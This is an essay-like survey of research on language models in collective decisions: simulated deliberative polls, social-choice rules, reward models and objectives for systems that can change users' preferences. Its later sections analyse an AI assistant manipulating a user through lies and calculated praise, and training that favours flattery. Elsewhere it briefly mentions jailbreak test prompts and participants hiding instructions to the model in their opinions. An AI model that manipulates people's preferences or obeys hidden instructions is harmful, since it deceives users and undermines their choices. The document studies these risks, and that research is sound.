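A second study, *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026), used America in One Room to test language models with a method called the Deliberative Polling Diagnostic. Wali and Tayyab gave the models the age, party, income and ten other characteristics of each participant in Dallas, then asked the survey questions before and after giving the models balanced briefing material. The diagnostic compares the change in the models' answers with the change in the real participants' answers, so a model can pass even if its starting answers don't match theirs.

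The clearest differences were on five questions about the other party's supporters, such as whether "those people" know enough. On a scale from 0 to 10, real participants became 0.21 points less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. Personas from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, five to seven times the human change. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab conclude that all five models failed.

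They call the underlying fault "self-sycophancy". A self-sycophantic model conforms to its own stereotype of the person it is playing, rather than flattering its user. If it associates Republicans with hostility towards Democrats, a briefing about immigration may prompt it to express more of that hostility, whatever the briefing contains.

To test this, the researchers named the parties. After the briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became harsher about the opposing party by 0.24 points and milder about their own by 1.09. Gemini's personas became milder about the opposing party and harsher about their own. Both models were given the same personas and briefing, so neither a general tendency to agree nor one towards hostility can explain the results.

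In another experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The personas' hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times as much as real people's hostility fell after a weekend of deliberation. Wali and Tayyab infer that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility, which seems right. But the result also shows that a shift in a model's answers may have little to do with reasons.

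The conclusion about DeepSeek is less certain. The models received only the briefing, while the people also had discussions and expert panels, and information alone had changed opinions little in earlier deliberative polls. A model whose answers hardly change after a briefing might therefore simulate fairly accurately a person who has only read one. The difference between DeepSeek and the human participants was also not quite statistically significant. The lack of discussions and expert panels doesn't explain the other models' results, because their answers shifted much further than people's did, or in the opposite direction.

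The study covers one American event, and its evidence for stereotyping comes only from the models' answers. Still, like the Korean study, it found that persona agents can change their opinions for reasons that have little to do with the deliberation being simulated. Letting the agents talk to one another did not solve the problem in the American study either. It made GPT-5.1's answers more like real people's but increased Gemini's exaggeration from about 6 times the human change to 18 times.

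### Surfacing arguments or representing people

Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated deliberation should not stand in for a public, but that it might help people find arguments and perspectives they had missed. Over a simulated debate, the average number of distinct reasons an agent gave rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and about three quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. Readers can judge these arguments on their merits without assuming that the agents represent anybody. Organizers of a real deliberative poll, for example, could first run a simulated one to look for gaps in their briefing materials.

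This use is also untested, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, because their surveys recorded people's opinions and not their arguments. The main danger is that a simulation will leave out arguments, because readers can reject a bad argument but can't notice a missing one. Personas that give nearly identical answers may well miss the reasons of unusual people. Researchers could test for this by running a simulation before a real deliberation and counting how many of the participants' arguments it produced, with a separate count for arguments that only a few made. If the simulation found the common arguments but missed most of the rare ones, organizers could use it to prepare for interviews with people from small or neglected groups, but not to replace those interviews.

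Daniel Jarrett and colleagues propose a more ambitious role for language models, as "digital representatives" in collective decisions, and *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Such a representative could be much better than a persona, because Ana's could start with her own words, including the reasons she gave in a reflective dialogue, and she could correct it. The Habermas Machine already uses a limited version of the idea when it predicts her ranking from her paragraph. The Korean results on demographic profiles therefore do not show that digital representatives will fail.

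These results show why deliberation is harder to delegate than voting. In one version of the Shin-Kori test, the prompt told each agent which side its real respondent had taken in the first survey. This brought the final percentages closer to the real panel's, but mostly because the agents took the side they were given. Agents that were not told a side often switched, though much of this happened even without input from other agents. Ana's representative would have to avoid both faults, keeping her position when the arguments are weak and changing it when she would. That requires a good prediction of her considered preference. HCH assumes perfect copies of the person for this purpose, but a language model would be a very imperfect copy.

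A fair test would have several hundred people deliberate in person while their AI representatives deliberated separately with the same information. Researchers would then check whether each representative's final position predicted its owner's final opinion better than the owner's initial opinion did. They would need to make this comparison person by person, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a group average. They should also have representatives reason alone, without seeing each other's arguments, to test whether the representatives' discussion added anything.

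Until a system passes such a test, it would be safer to let Ana's representative read long documents, report arguments that might change her mind, and suggest how she might rank the options. This would save Ana much of the time deliberation takes, but she would still decide for herself whether an argument had changed her mind.

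## Why fairness and social choice may need learned preference models

Even a perfect AI representative for Ana would not settle the town's bus timetable, because her neighbors want other things and the town can have only one timetable. Social choice is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. The input to such a rule is a preference profile, a table with a row for each person and a column for each option, where each cell records how that person ranks or values that option. The argument for learned preference models is that for many decisions most of the cells are empty, and no survey could fill them.

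### Filling in the table

Voters can rank five candidates fairly easily. But a group that wants to rank 20 policies has 190 pairs to compare, and a group that wants to agree on a text has unlimited options, most of which nobody has written yet. Training a chatbot is harder still. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that annotators compare only a few answers to a few prompts. The reward model then has to generalize to answers nobody has compared, prompts nobody has tried, and users who weren't annotators.

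Some platforms already predict missing votes. On X, users rate how helpful the notes on misleading posts are, but most people rate only a few. As Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain, X's algorithm fits a formula to the ratings it has and uses it to estimate the others:

predicted rating of note n by user u = m + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here m is a constant, i_u is how generously the user rates notes, f_u × f_n is large when the user and the note share a viewpoint, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X selects notes with a high i_n. If only one political camp likes a note, f_u × f_n accounts for most of its good ratings, so i_n stays low. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, also infers the votes people did not cast, with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%.

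A group can also settle many questions by sampling. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) studies decisions based on randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue, such as Ana's view of the timetable and a stranger's view of the library. If every issue is a yes-or-no question and the sample is large enough, the overall policy that agrees with the most sampled answers is close to the best policy for the whole population. The required sample size grows with the variety of policies available and with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes at least four times as many answers. This is a form of learning, because the policy has to generalize from the sampled issues to all the others.

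### Three winners from one profile

Suppose a hundred people have to choose among three options, and we have a complete table of how much each person values each option. In practice, such a table is usually incomplete.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 people | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 45 people | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Between them, four common rules select three different options. Majority rule counts first choices. The Borda count gives each option two points for every person who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. The third rule selects the option with the highest total utility, and the fourth selects the one that gives the worst-off person the highest utility.

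| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 55 | 45 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 110 | 90 | 100 | A |
| Total utility | 550 | 615 | 600 | B |
| Worst-off person | 0 | 3 | 6 | C |

Now suppose that these are first answers, and that after time, information and argument, 12 of the 55 come to share the other group's values, making the groups 43 and 57. Majority rule and the Borda count now both choose B. The Borda scores are 114 for B, 100 for C and 86 for A. The other two rules keep their winners. A preference model that predicted all 100 first answers correctly would be right about 88 of the considered preferences, but a majority vote based on its predictions would choose A, when the considered majority is for B.

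The disagreement between rules has a deeper cause than an unlucky choice of numbers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, summarize the theorem with which Kenneth Arrow founded modern social choice theory in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and he asked for four things:

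- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences, meets all four conditions. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that designers should relax the fourth, but there are many ways to do so. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three respected voting methods each put a different option first.

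Better predictions cannot settle which method to use. Revel and Pénigaud infer that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure for finding it, and they compare the output of such tools to a compass rather than a fixed landmark. That seems right when reasonable rules disagree, as they do about A, B and C, but the group has much better grounds for calling an answer its own if every reasonable rule produces it.

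### What fairness criteria need

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but many ideas of fairness need more than rankings. A rule that protects the worst-off person needs utilities that are comparable between people, to count the 45 people who get nothing from A as worse off than the 55 who get 3 from B. Choices and rankings don't provide such utilities, because doubling all of Ana's utilities would leave both her choices and her ranking the same.

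One popular remedy is to rescale everyone's values so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. C is then worth 3/7, or about 0.43, to each of the 55 people and 0.6 to each of the 45. The totals become 55 for A, 45 for B and about 51 for C, so A now has the highest total instead of B. A preference model can fill in missing values on whichever scale its designers adopt, but the designers still have to justify that scale. One option is to tie the numbers to descriptions, such as "this statement captures my view very well", and hope that people use the words in much the same way.

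Another criterion, envy-freeness, applies when people receive different things. An allocation of garden plots is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's plot than their own. To check this for 50 people and 50 plots, a town needs each person's value for every plot, or 2,500 values. A model could predict most of these values from each person's answers to a few questions about sunlight, soil and the walk from home.

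Individual fairness requires an organization to treat similar people similarly, but people can disagree about who is similar. Two applicants for a council flat may have the same income but differ in health, or in how long they have waited. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, which is too many for people to judge, so they could judge a few hundred and a model could extend their judgments to the rest. The model would learn people's views of what should count, which may differ from what they want for themselves.

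### What one reward model does with disagreement

Training a chatbot on pooled comparisons also combines people's preferences, as voting does. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks the answers by their Borda counts.

They define an answer's Borda count as its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer, which ranks answers in the same order as counting points would. If random members of the group of one hundred compare the three options, A beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its average is 55%. C averages 50% and B averages 45%.

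Fitting the model raises an option's score when the formula predicts fewer wins than the data show, and lowers it when the formula predicts too many. At the best fit, every option's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. In this example the fitted scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and -0.13 for B. The formula then predicts that A beats C 53% of the time and B 57% of the time. Both figures are slightly wrong, but their average matches A's actual average of 55%. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda counts.

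The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair and lets each answer have any score. Real reward models learn from sparse data and give similar answers similar scores, so they only approximate the Borda count. The voting rule also depends on how developers prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each pair to the majority's choice. A majority of 51 to 49 then counts as much as one of 99 to 1, and the fitted model ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

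The Borda count has known weaknesses that pooled training may share, including sensitivity to near-duplicates. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, B', identical to B except for a clumsy last sentence, and everyone ranks it just below B. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, A gets 165 points, C gets 155 and B gets 190. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. This violates Arrow's fourth condition. It matters in practice because language models produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions in the data may be unrelated to what people want.

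The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for students from low-income families, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less. Poorer students may then never learn how they could afford college, even though mentioning the grant would only have been a minor annoyance to the majority.

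Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons from a mixed population cannot always reveal which option has the highest average utility. In the example of the hundred people, if the 55 valued B at 1 instead of 3, all their rankings and comparisons would stay the same, but B's total would fall from 615 to 505 and C would have the highest total. Pooling is safer when the disagreement is only noise. If each judgment equals a shared utility plus an independent random error with the same distribution for every answer, the fitted model usually ranks answers by average utility.

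Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a spread of scores for each answer instead of one score. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. The test prompts were "jailbreaks", requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the low end of its spread reduced this to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68% to 66%.

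Developers can tell from a wide spread that people disagree, but not which students need to hear about the grant. A model given information about who is asking could mention the grant only to the students who need it. In such cases, people can get different responses, so no one's preference has to override anyone else's. But everyone in the town has to live with the same timetable, so its planners need both predictions for each person and a rule for combining them.

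### Virtual democracy

Virtual democracy is the simplest way to combine learned preference models with social choice. Each person judges a manageable number of sample cases, and the designers fit a separate preference model to each person's answers. When a new case comes up, the models predict how each person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed such a system for ethical dilemmas in 2018. They used judgments about self-driving cars that 1.3 million people had given on the Moral Machine website. Their system learns from these judgments in advance, so that it can choose quickly when there is no time for a vote, as when a car is about to crash.

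In WeBuildAI (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues applied the idea to a service that takes surplus food to charities. The people involved disagree about how much distance, poverty and past deliveries should matter in deciding where each donation goes. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff helped build models of their own views, and the system used the Borda count to combine the models' rankings of possible recipients. Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs. This is encouraging, though people could be confident in a model and still object to some of the recipients it ranks highest.

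Food donations suit the method because the decisions are frequent and small, and the options are easy to describe. People wouldn't attend a meeting about every donation, so the realistic alternative is a dispatcher's habit or a fixed formula, both of which also leave most people out. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) note in *Generative Social Choice* that systems of this kind choose from a fixed set of alternatives, which makes them unsuitable for writing a policy or summarizing a debate.

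### Choosing statements that nobody has written yet

Fish and colleagues extend the approach to open-ended texts. They summarize a population's opinions in a short list, or slate, of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. Their proofs assume a source that answers two kinds of query perfectly, and their experiments measure how well a language model answers them.

A discriminative query, DISC(i, α), returns how much person i would agree with statement α. A generative query, GEN(S, r), returns a new statement chosen so that its r-th most enthusiastic supporter in a set of people S likes it as much as possible. The statement may delight only one person if r is 1, but it has to be tolerable to everyone if r equals the size of S.

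With a hundred people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process first searches for the statement that can best satisfy 20 of the hundred. It assigns that statement to the 20 who like it most, then repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement after five rounds.

Fish and colleagues prove that, with perfect queries, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. A group of at least 20 people is large enough to deserve a statement of its own. The guarantee rules out any slate where the members of such a group would all rate some missing statement "excellent" but all rate their assigned statements lower. The same holds for any statement anyone could write and any level of rating.

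A language model can read only so many people's opinions at once, and this limits when a process can guarantee representation. If each generative query can cover only somewhat fewer people than one statement should represent, no process can guarantee it. Even if each query can cover an eighth of the population, a process may need exponentially many queries. But the proofs rely on contrived populations in which every small group has a favorite statement that nobody else likes. If opinions have more structure, random samples are enough with high probability, and the sample size depends on the number of statements and the complexity of opinion, not on the size of the population.

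In a pilot added in 2024, Fish and colleagues asked a hundred Americans about abortion policy. GPT-4o answered the queries with help from a clustering algorithm. It was bad at spotting which people might agree, so the algorithm formed the groups and GPT-4o wrote statements for them. A new sample of a hundred people then rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

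| | Full process | Five statements written directly by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who would all have been better represented, at some common level of rating, by a statement from the other slate. Both figures are well below the 20 that would violate the guarantee, although the researchers could check only the ten statements that people had rated. The ratings came from real people, so they don't depend on GPT-4o's predictions. By these ratings, simply asking GPT-4o for five statements worked nearly as well. On a familiar topic with well-known positions, the main advantage of the longer process may be that people can check its steps.

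Some decisions require a single statement. *Deliberative Machines*, Blair's thesis at the University of Waterloo, treats writing one as a series of choices of the next word or word fragment. For each participant, a language model given that person's opinion estimates how the text should continue. The thesis combines these models in two ways. One is a lottery over statements that maximizes Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. The other is a search for the statement that gives the worst-off participant the highest utility.

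The Nash lottery guarantees that no group could do better for all its members with only its proportional share of the probability, a property called the core. In the group of one hundred, the lottery chooses C with a probability of 92.5% and B with 7.5%, so each of the 55 can expect 5.775 and each of the 45 can expect 6.3. If the 55 instead had a 55% chance of dictating the result and got nothing otherwise, they would pick A and each expect only 5.5. With a 45% chance, each of the 45 would expect 4.5.

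The search for a single statement had a better worst-case score than the thesis's baseline methods. The score is based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. This result is therefore evidence that the search finds statements that score well under the models of the participants, which is weaker than evidence that the participants themselves would feel represented.

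### How well models predict individuals

All these guarantees depend on how accurate the predictions are. Fish and colleagues tested theirs by hiding one of each participant's five ratings and asking GPT-4o to predict it from the other four and from written answers that had taken a median of 26 minutes. On the seven-point scale, the predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. When the two ratings came from different people rating the same statement, it did so 83.3% of the time, so its accuracy didn't come only from recognizing popular statements.

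Long interviews also work well. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the transcript of a roughly two-hour interview with each participant and had it answer a survey as that person. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Revel and Pénigaud describe this as 85% accuracy, but it is relative to people's own consistency. If Ana repeats 80% of her answers, a model at this level would match about 68% of all her answers.

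Comparing a model with a person's own consistency is fair, since no model should be expected to predict Ana's wavering. But it can make a model seem more reliable than it is for a particular decision. Surveys include many questions on which most people agree, and the hard cases are often those on which people waver most. The verbal reward models from the reflective dialogues, for example, often misjudged what a participant would call respectful. Predictions also depend on the information a model has about someone. Revel and Pénigaud report that prompts with only demographic facts gave more biased predictions than rich interviews did, which fits the poor results of the Korean personas.

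GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may predict better. But a better model would still need to predict what people conclude after long deliberation, and all these tests scored predictions against what people said in a survey.

### How errors and strategic answers reach the decision

In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) allow the queries to be imperfect. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β. A generated statement may get only a fraction γ of the possible support, fall short of the requested level of agreement by δ, or be the best only among statements shorter than the length limit.

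Boehmer and colleagues prove that a modified process still guarantees representation, though the guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow. To have a valid complaint, a group must now be d times as large as before, and its members must lose out by more than b rating levels, where d and b depend on the errors. If d were 1.5, a group of 20 in the abortion pilot would have no guarantee, but a group of 30 would. Boehmer and colleagues also show that no other process could do much better. A designer can run the process without knowing the size of the errors, but still has to measure them to know whether the guarantee is strong enough to be useful.

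Whether a model's errors favor one side can matter more than how many it makes. Suppose a large population splits 55 to 45 between A and B, and a model places each person in the right group 87% of the time, with equally frequent mistakes in both directions. It will estimate support for A at about 53.7%, so the margin shrinks but A still wins. A second model places every supporter of B correctly but misplaces one in eight supporters of A. It is right about 93% of people, yet it estimates support for A at only 48%, so B wins. More data won't correct this bias, just as it won't correct the effects of wording on annotators. One-sided errors are likely if a model predicts some groups' preferences less accurately, or if it is trained on first answers and reflection moves people mainly in one direction.

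People may also mislead the model on purpose. When the original hundred people rank honestly, A wins the Borda count with 110 points to C's 100. If 11 of the 45 who prefer B put C first instead, C gets 111 points and wins. Those 11 benefit from lying, because they value C at 6 and A at 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive, because pooled training approximates the Borda count.

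Utilities are even easier to exaggerate than rankings. If the 55 claim that B and C are worth nothing to them, A wins on total utility, with 550 against 450 and 270 for the others. A learned model also reuses each false answer in every later case, but people who don't know what those cases will be can't easily tell which lie would help them. If a system reads free text, participants can also attack it more crudely, by hiding instructions to the language model in their opinions. Fish and colleagues say their process needs protection against this before anyone uses it for important decisions.

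### Inference, deliberation and consent

Revel and Pénigaud object that most of these tools infer preferences, whereas deliberation is supposed to transform them. A model may predict that Ana would accept a later last bus if she heard from the drivers. But she hasn't heard from them, so she has learned nothing, they have not had to answer her, and she has no more reason than before to accept the result. Revel and Pénigaud make a partial exception for the Habermas Machine, which lets people criticize a draft and reconsider.

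This is a strong objection to replacing a deliberation that could have taken place, but a weaker one when there would otherwise be no deliberation, as with a thousand food deliveries. Designers can also have people reflect before the model learns from them. Revel and Pénigaud suggest something similar, in which a language model would question people about their views, offer opposing arguments, and summarize what they conclude. Their version may do without individual predictions, which they think reduce a debate to numbers, but they concede that this would make the result harder to interpret. Ana can at least inspect and correct an explicit table of predicted preferences.

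Revel and Pénigaud's other objection is that predicting consent can't replace obtaining it. A hospital would still have to ask patients whether they agree to an operation, even if it could predict their answers with 95% accuracy. Voting has authority partly because everyone can see how it works and that each vote counts equally. People can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand, and a language model can't be held accountable for its decisions as an official can. They therefore accept such tools for exploring what a public might want but reject them for binding decisions.

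One reply is to let people confirm the result. Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify": participants would vote on the slate generated by the language model alongside statements from other participants, and would adopt the slate only if no rival statement revealed an unrepresented group. This works for a slate of five statements, but people can't confirm every food delivery. For decisions like those, people could consent to the procedure instead, if they can see how their own model votes, correct or withdraw the model, and appeal to a person who can overrule the system. This is real consent, but weaker than consent to each decision, so it best suits small, reversible decisions.

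### Asking a small assembly

A town could instead choose a hundred residents at random, inform them well and let them decide. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on research into citizens' assemblies to select people whose feedback can represent everyone's. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust.

An assembly gives considered judgments directly, and its sampling error is well understood. If 55% of a large town would prefer A after deliberating, a random assembly of 100 will contain a majority for B about 13% of the time. With 1,000 members the chance is below 0.1%. We can't calculate a preference model's chance of error this way, because the model may err consistently in one direction, and nobody can calculate the size of that error without asking people.

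Real assemblies fall short of this ideal. Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8% to 13% of those invited agree to take part, and quotas for age or income cannot correct for every difference between people who accept and people who decline. Organizers also choose the experts and usually the question. Yet the members take responsibility for their proposals as a group, which a set of predictions cannot do.

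For a single important decision with a few options, such as whether to close a hospital, an assembly seems clearly better. But it can't rule on thousands of cases or judge every sentence a chatbot might write. For those, a town could have the assembly choose the voting rule and judge a few hundred varied cases after deliberation, then train models on most of those judgments and test them on the rest. The test should report errors separately for each side of a dispute, since an average could hide errors that change the outcome.

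## Telling reflection apart from influence

Reflective dialogue, deliberation and hindsight feedback all treat people's later judgments as better evidence than their first ones. This is sensible if people change their minds because they have learned something. But a system that helps people reflect also changes what they want, and if it is rewarded for their later approval, it can get that approval either by bringing about better outcomes or by making people easier to please.

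### Two stories with the same numbers

Suppose Ana spends her Saturdays on her garden plot. An assistant can leave her alone or start a series of conversations that will lead her to give up the plot for something else. These are the values of the two outcomes to Ana as she is now and as she will be in a year.

| | Earlier Ana | Later Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaves her alone | 6 | 6 |
| The assistant intervenes | 3 | 9 |

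The assistant should intervene if we judge by Ana's later preferences (9 points against 6), but not if we judge by her earlier ones (3 against 6). Adding the two scores gives 12 for either choice, and assumes that a point means the same to the earlier and the later Ana.

In one story that fits the table, the assistant plays Ana some cello music, tells her truthfully that adults can learn to play well enough for a local orchestra, and finds her a teacher. Earlier Ana thinks a Saturday of scales sounds dull, but later Ana loves it. In another story, the assistant tells her falsely that the other gardeners laugh at her, then praises her every time she opens a game about collecting virtual plants. Later Ana would refuse to give up the game. Most people would welcome the first change and object to the second, but the numbers in the table are the same for both.

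Hindsight feedback helped shoppers whose wants stayed fixed, but it would not help here. If the conversations have changed what Ana wants, her later rating will be based on wants the assistant helped to shape.

### Preferences that the system can change

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes a state s, takes an action a that leads to a new state s′, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The reward function R never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its model adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her evaluations. The reward is now R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can have different rewards under different values of θ. The system's actions also affect the next θ.

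In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now wants the system never to show him these theories, even if he comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would want the system always to show them to him.

| | The system does nothing | The system intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the original self | 10 | -100 |
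| Value to the changed self | -100 | 100 |

The same table also describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but after exercising she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana, and no rule based only on these numbers can do both.

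Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model is incomplete and should include anything relevant to the difference between Bob and Diana, but they doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information in practice. A designer could write separate rules for Bob and Diana, but a general-purpose assistant will meet far too many such cases for designers to write a rule for each.

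### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person evaluates each step. The last two columns show what the system would do with Bob and Diana, if they start in their original states, and with a third person, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. The system could motivate Derek to become one, but he would then hate a poet's life.

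| Objective | Who evaluates each step | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Intervene | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Intervene | Intervene |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Intervene |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Do nothing | Intervene |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, if the system leaves their preferences on their natural course | Do nothing | Do nothing |
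| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Intervene |
| Privileged reward | A version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Real-time reward favors influence whenever the benefits last long enough, even though it sounds fair because each self judges its own experience. Over two steps, influencing Bob scores -100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30. The same happens with Ana if earlier Ana judges the first Saturday and later Ana judges the rest. The scores are equal after two Saturdays, but after three, intervening scores 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 and not intervening scores 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences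 and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

Final reward is worse because it ignores the original self's objections. A system with this objective would influence Bob even if it could act for only one step.

Initial reward ignores any change in preferences, but it can still lead the system to cause one, because the best outcome by a person's original standards may also change the person, as it does with Derek. This objective can also keep people from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he lost interest it would try to draw him back. Retraining the system from time to time might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same.

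Natural shifts reward allows for the ways people would change anyway, but it doesn't help them improve beyond that, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, so it would also prevent a tutoring system from giving a student a love of mathematics that she wouldn't otherwise have acquired.

A myopic system can't plan long-term manipulation, but it also can't account for the long-term harms of its actions. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that doesn't plan ahead would favor it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right version of the person, but choosing that version is the original problem. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged-reward approach.

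ParetoUD is their own proposal. It allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

E[total R_θ with the policy] ≥ E[total R_θ with no action], for every θ

From the policies that pass, it picks one where any change that helps one version of the person would hurt another. This protects every version, but often the only policy that passes is doing nothing. The cello and the plant game both fail, because earlier Ana values each at 3 and her garden at 6.

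Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that maximize engagement over time are optimizing something close to real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why training can favor flattery, as it did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

They conclude that designers have to choose between being very cautious and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose preferences change.

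### Preferences about being changed

Someone helping a friend can consider how she is changing as well as what she ends up wanting. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about how a person changes. Franklin and colleagues call these "preference-change preferences" and treat them as essential to any account of manipulation. They cite the view that subliminal influence is wrong because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. On a related view, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice.

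These preferences distinguish Ana's two stories. The earlier Ana may find the idea of practicing scales dull and still be happy for good music to change her mind. She is unlikely to feel the same about lies and calculated praise. She can therefore approve or reject a method of persuasion without knowing what its result will be.

This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system could also change her views about which methods are acceptable. Franklin and colleagues add that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Such people might reject a standard that relies only on calm reflection.

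### Reflective endorsement as a constraint

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds limits on preference change into the system's task. The system still tries to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being, but may use only policies that meet certain constraints on how the person changes. The paper is a theoretical sketch with no experiments.

One constraint is reflective endorsement. If τ is everything that happens up to time T, and θ_T is what the person wants at that time, the constraint is

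D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back. It is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

Using endorsement as a constraint is safer than maximizing it, because the system gains nothing by raising Ana's approval beyond the threshold. But the system can still reach the threshold by changing Ana. She would give both the cello and the plant game a 9, so both would pass. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in final reward. The result also depends on the choice of T, since Ana might love the game in June and regret it by December. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time, though a manipulation that the person never regrets would still pass.

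The other constraints therefore have to do much to separate reflection from influence. "Epistemic integrity" requires that the factual errors behind a person's preferences do not grow, on average. This rules out telling Ana that the gardeners laugh at her, but an assistant that relied on praise alone might still meet the requirement.

"Bounded influence" limits how far a system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. Let Δ(t) be the distance between her expected preferences at time t with the system and with the baseline. The constraint limits Δ(t) at each step and its sum over time. It depends on the size of a change and not its cause, so it restricts the cello and the plant game equally if they move Ana's preferences equally far.

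Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each step to control the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures the total distance from the baseline. With a limit of 15, Ana's preferences could jump 14 points from the baseline overnight but could never drift 20 points from it, even over ten years. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step, so if a step is a month, a permanent shift of 10 points uses up a budget of 120 in a year.

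A different baseline can make the constraint more reasonable. In education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention, which would allow it to change students as much as good teaching normally does. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences come from addiction or discrimination. But much of the moral judgment is then made in choosing the baseline, because a designer who chose a casino could justify almost any influence on users.

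One further constraint limits conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, which would give the assistant a good reason to suggest that Ana rent a cello before she gives up her plot.

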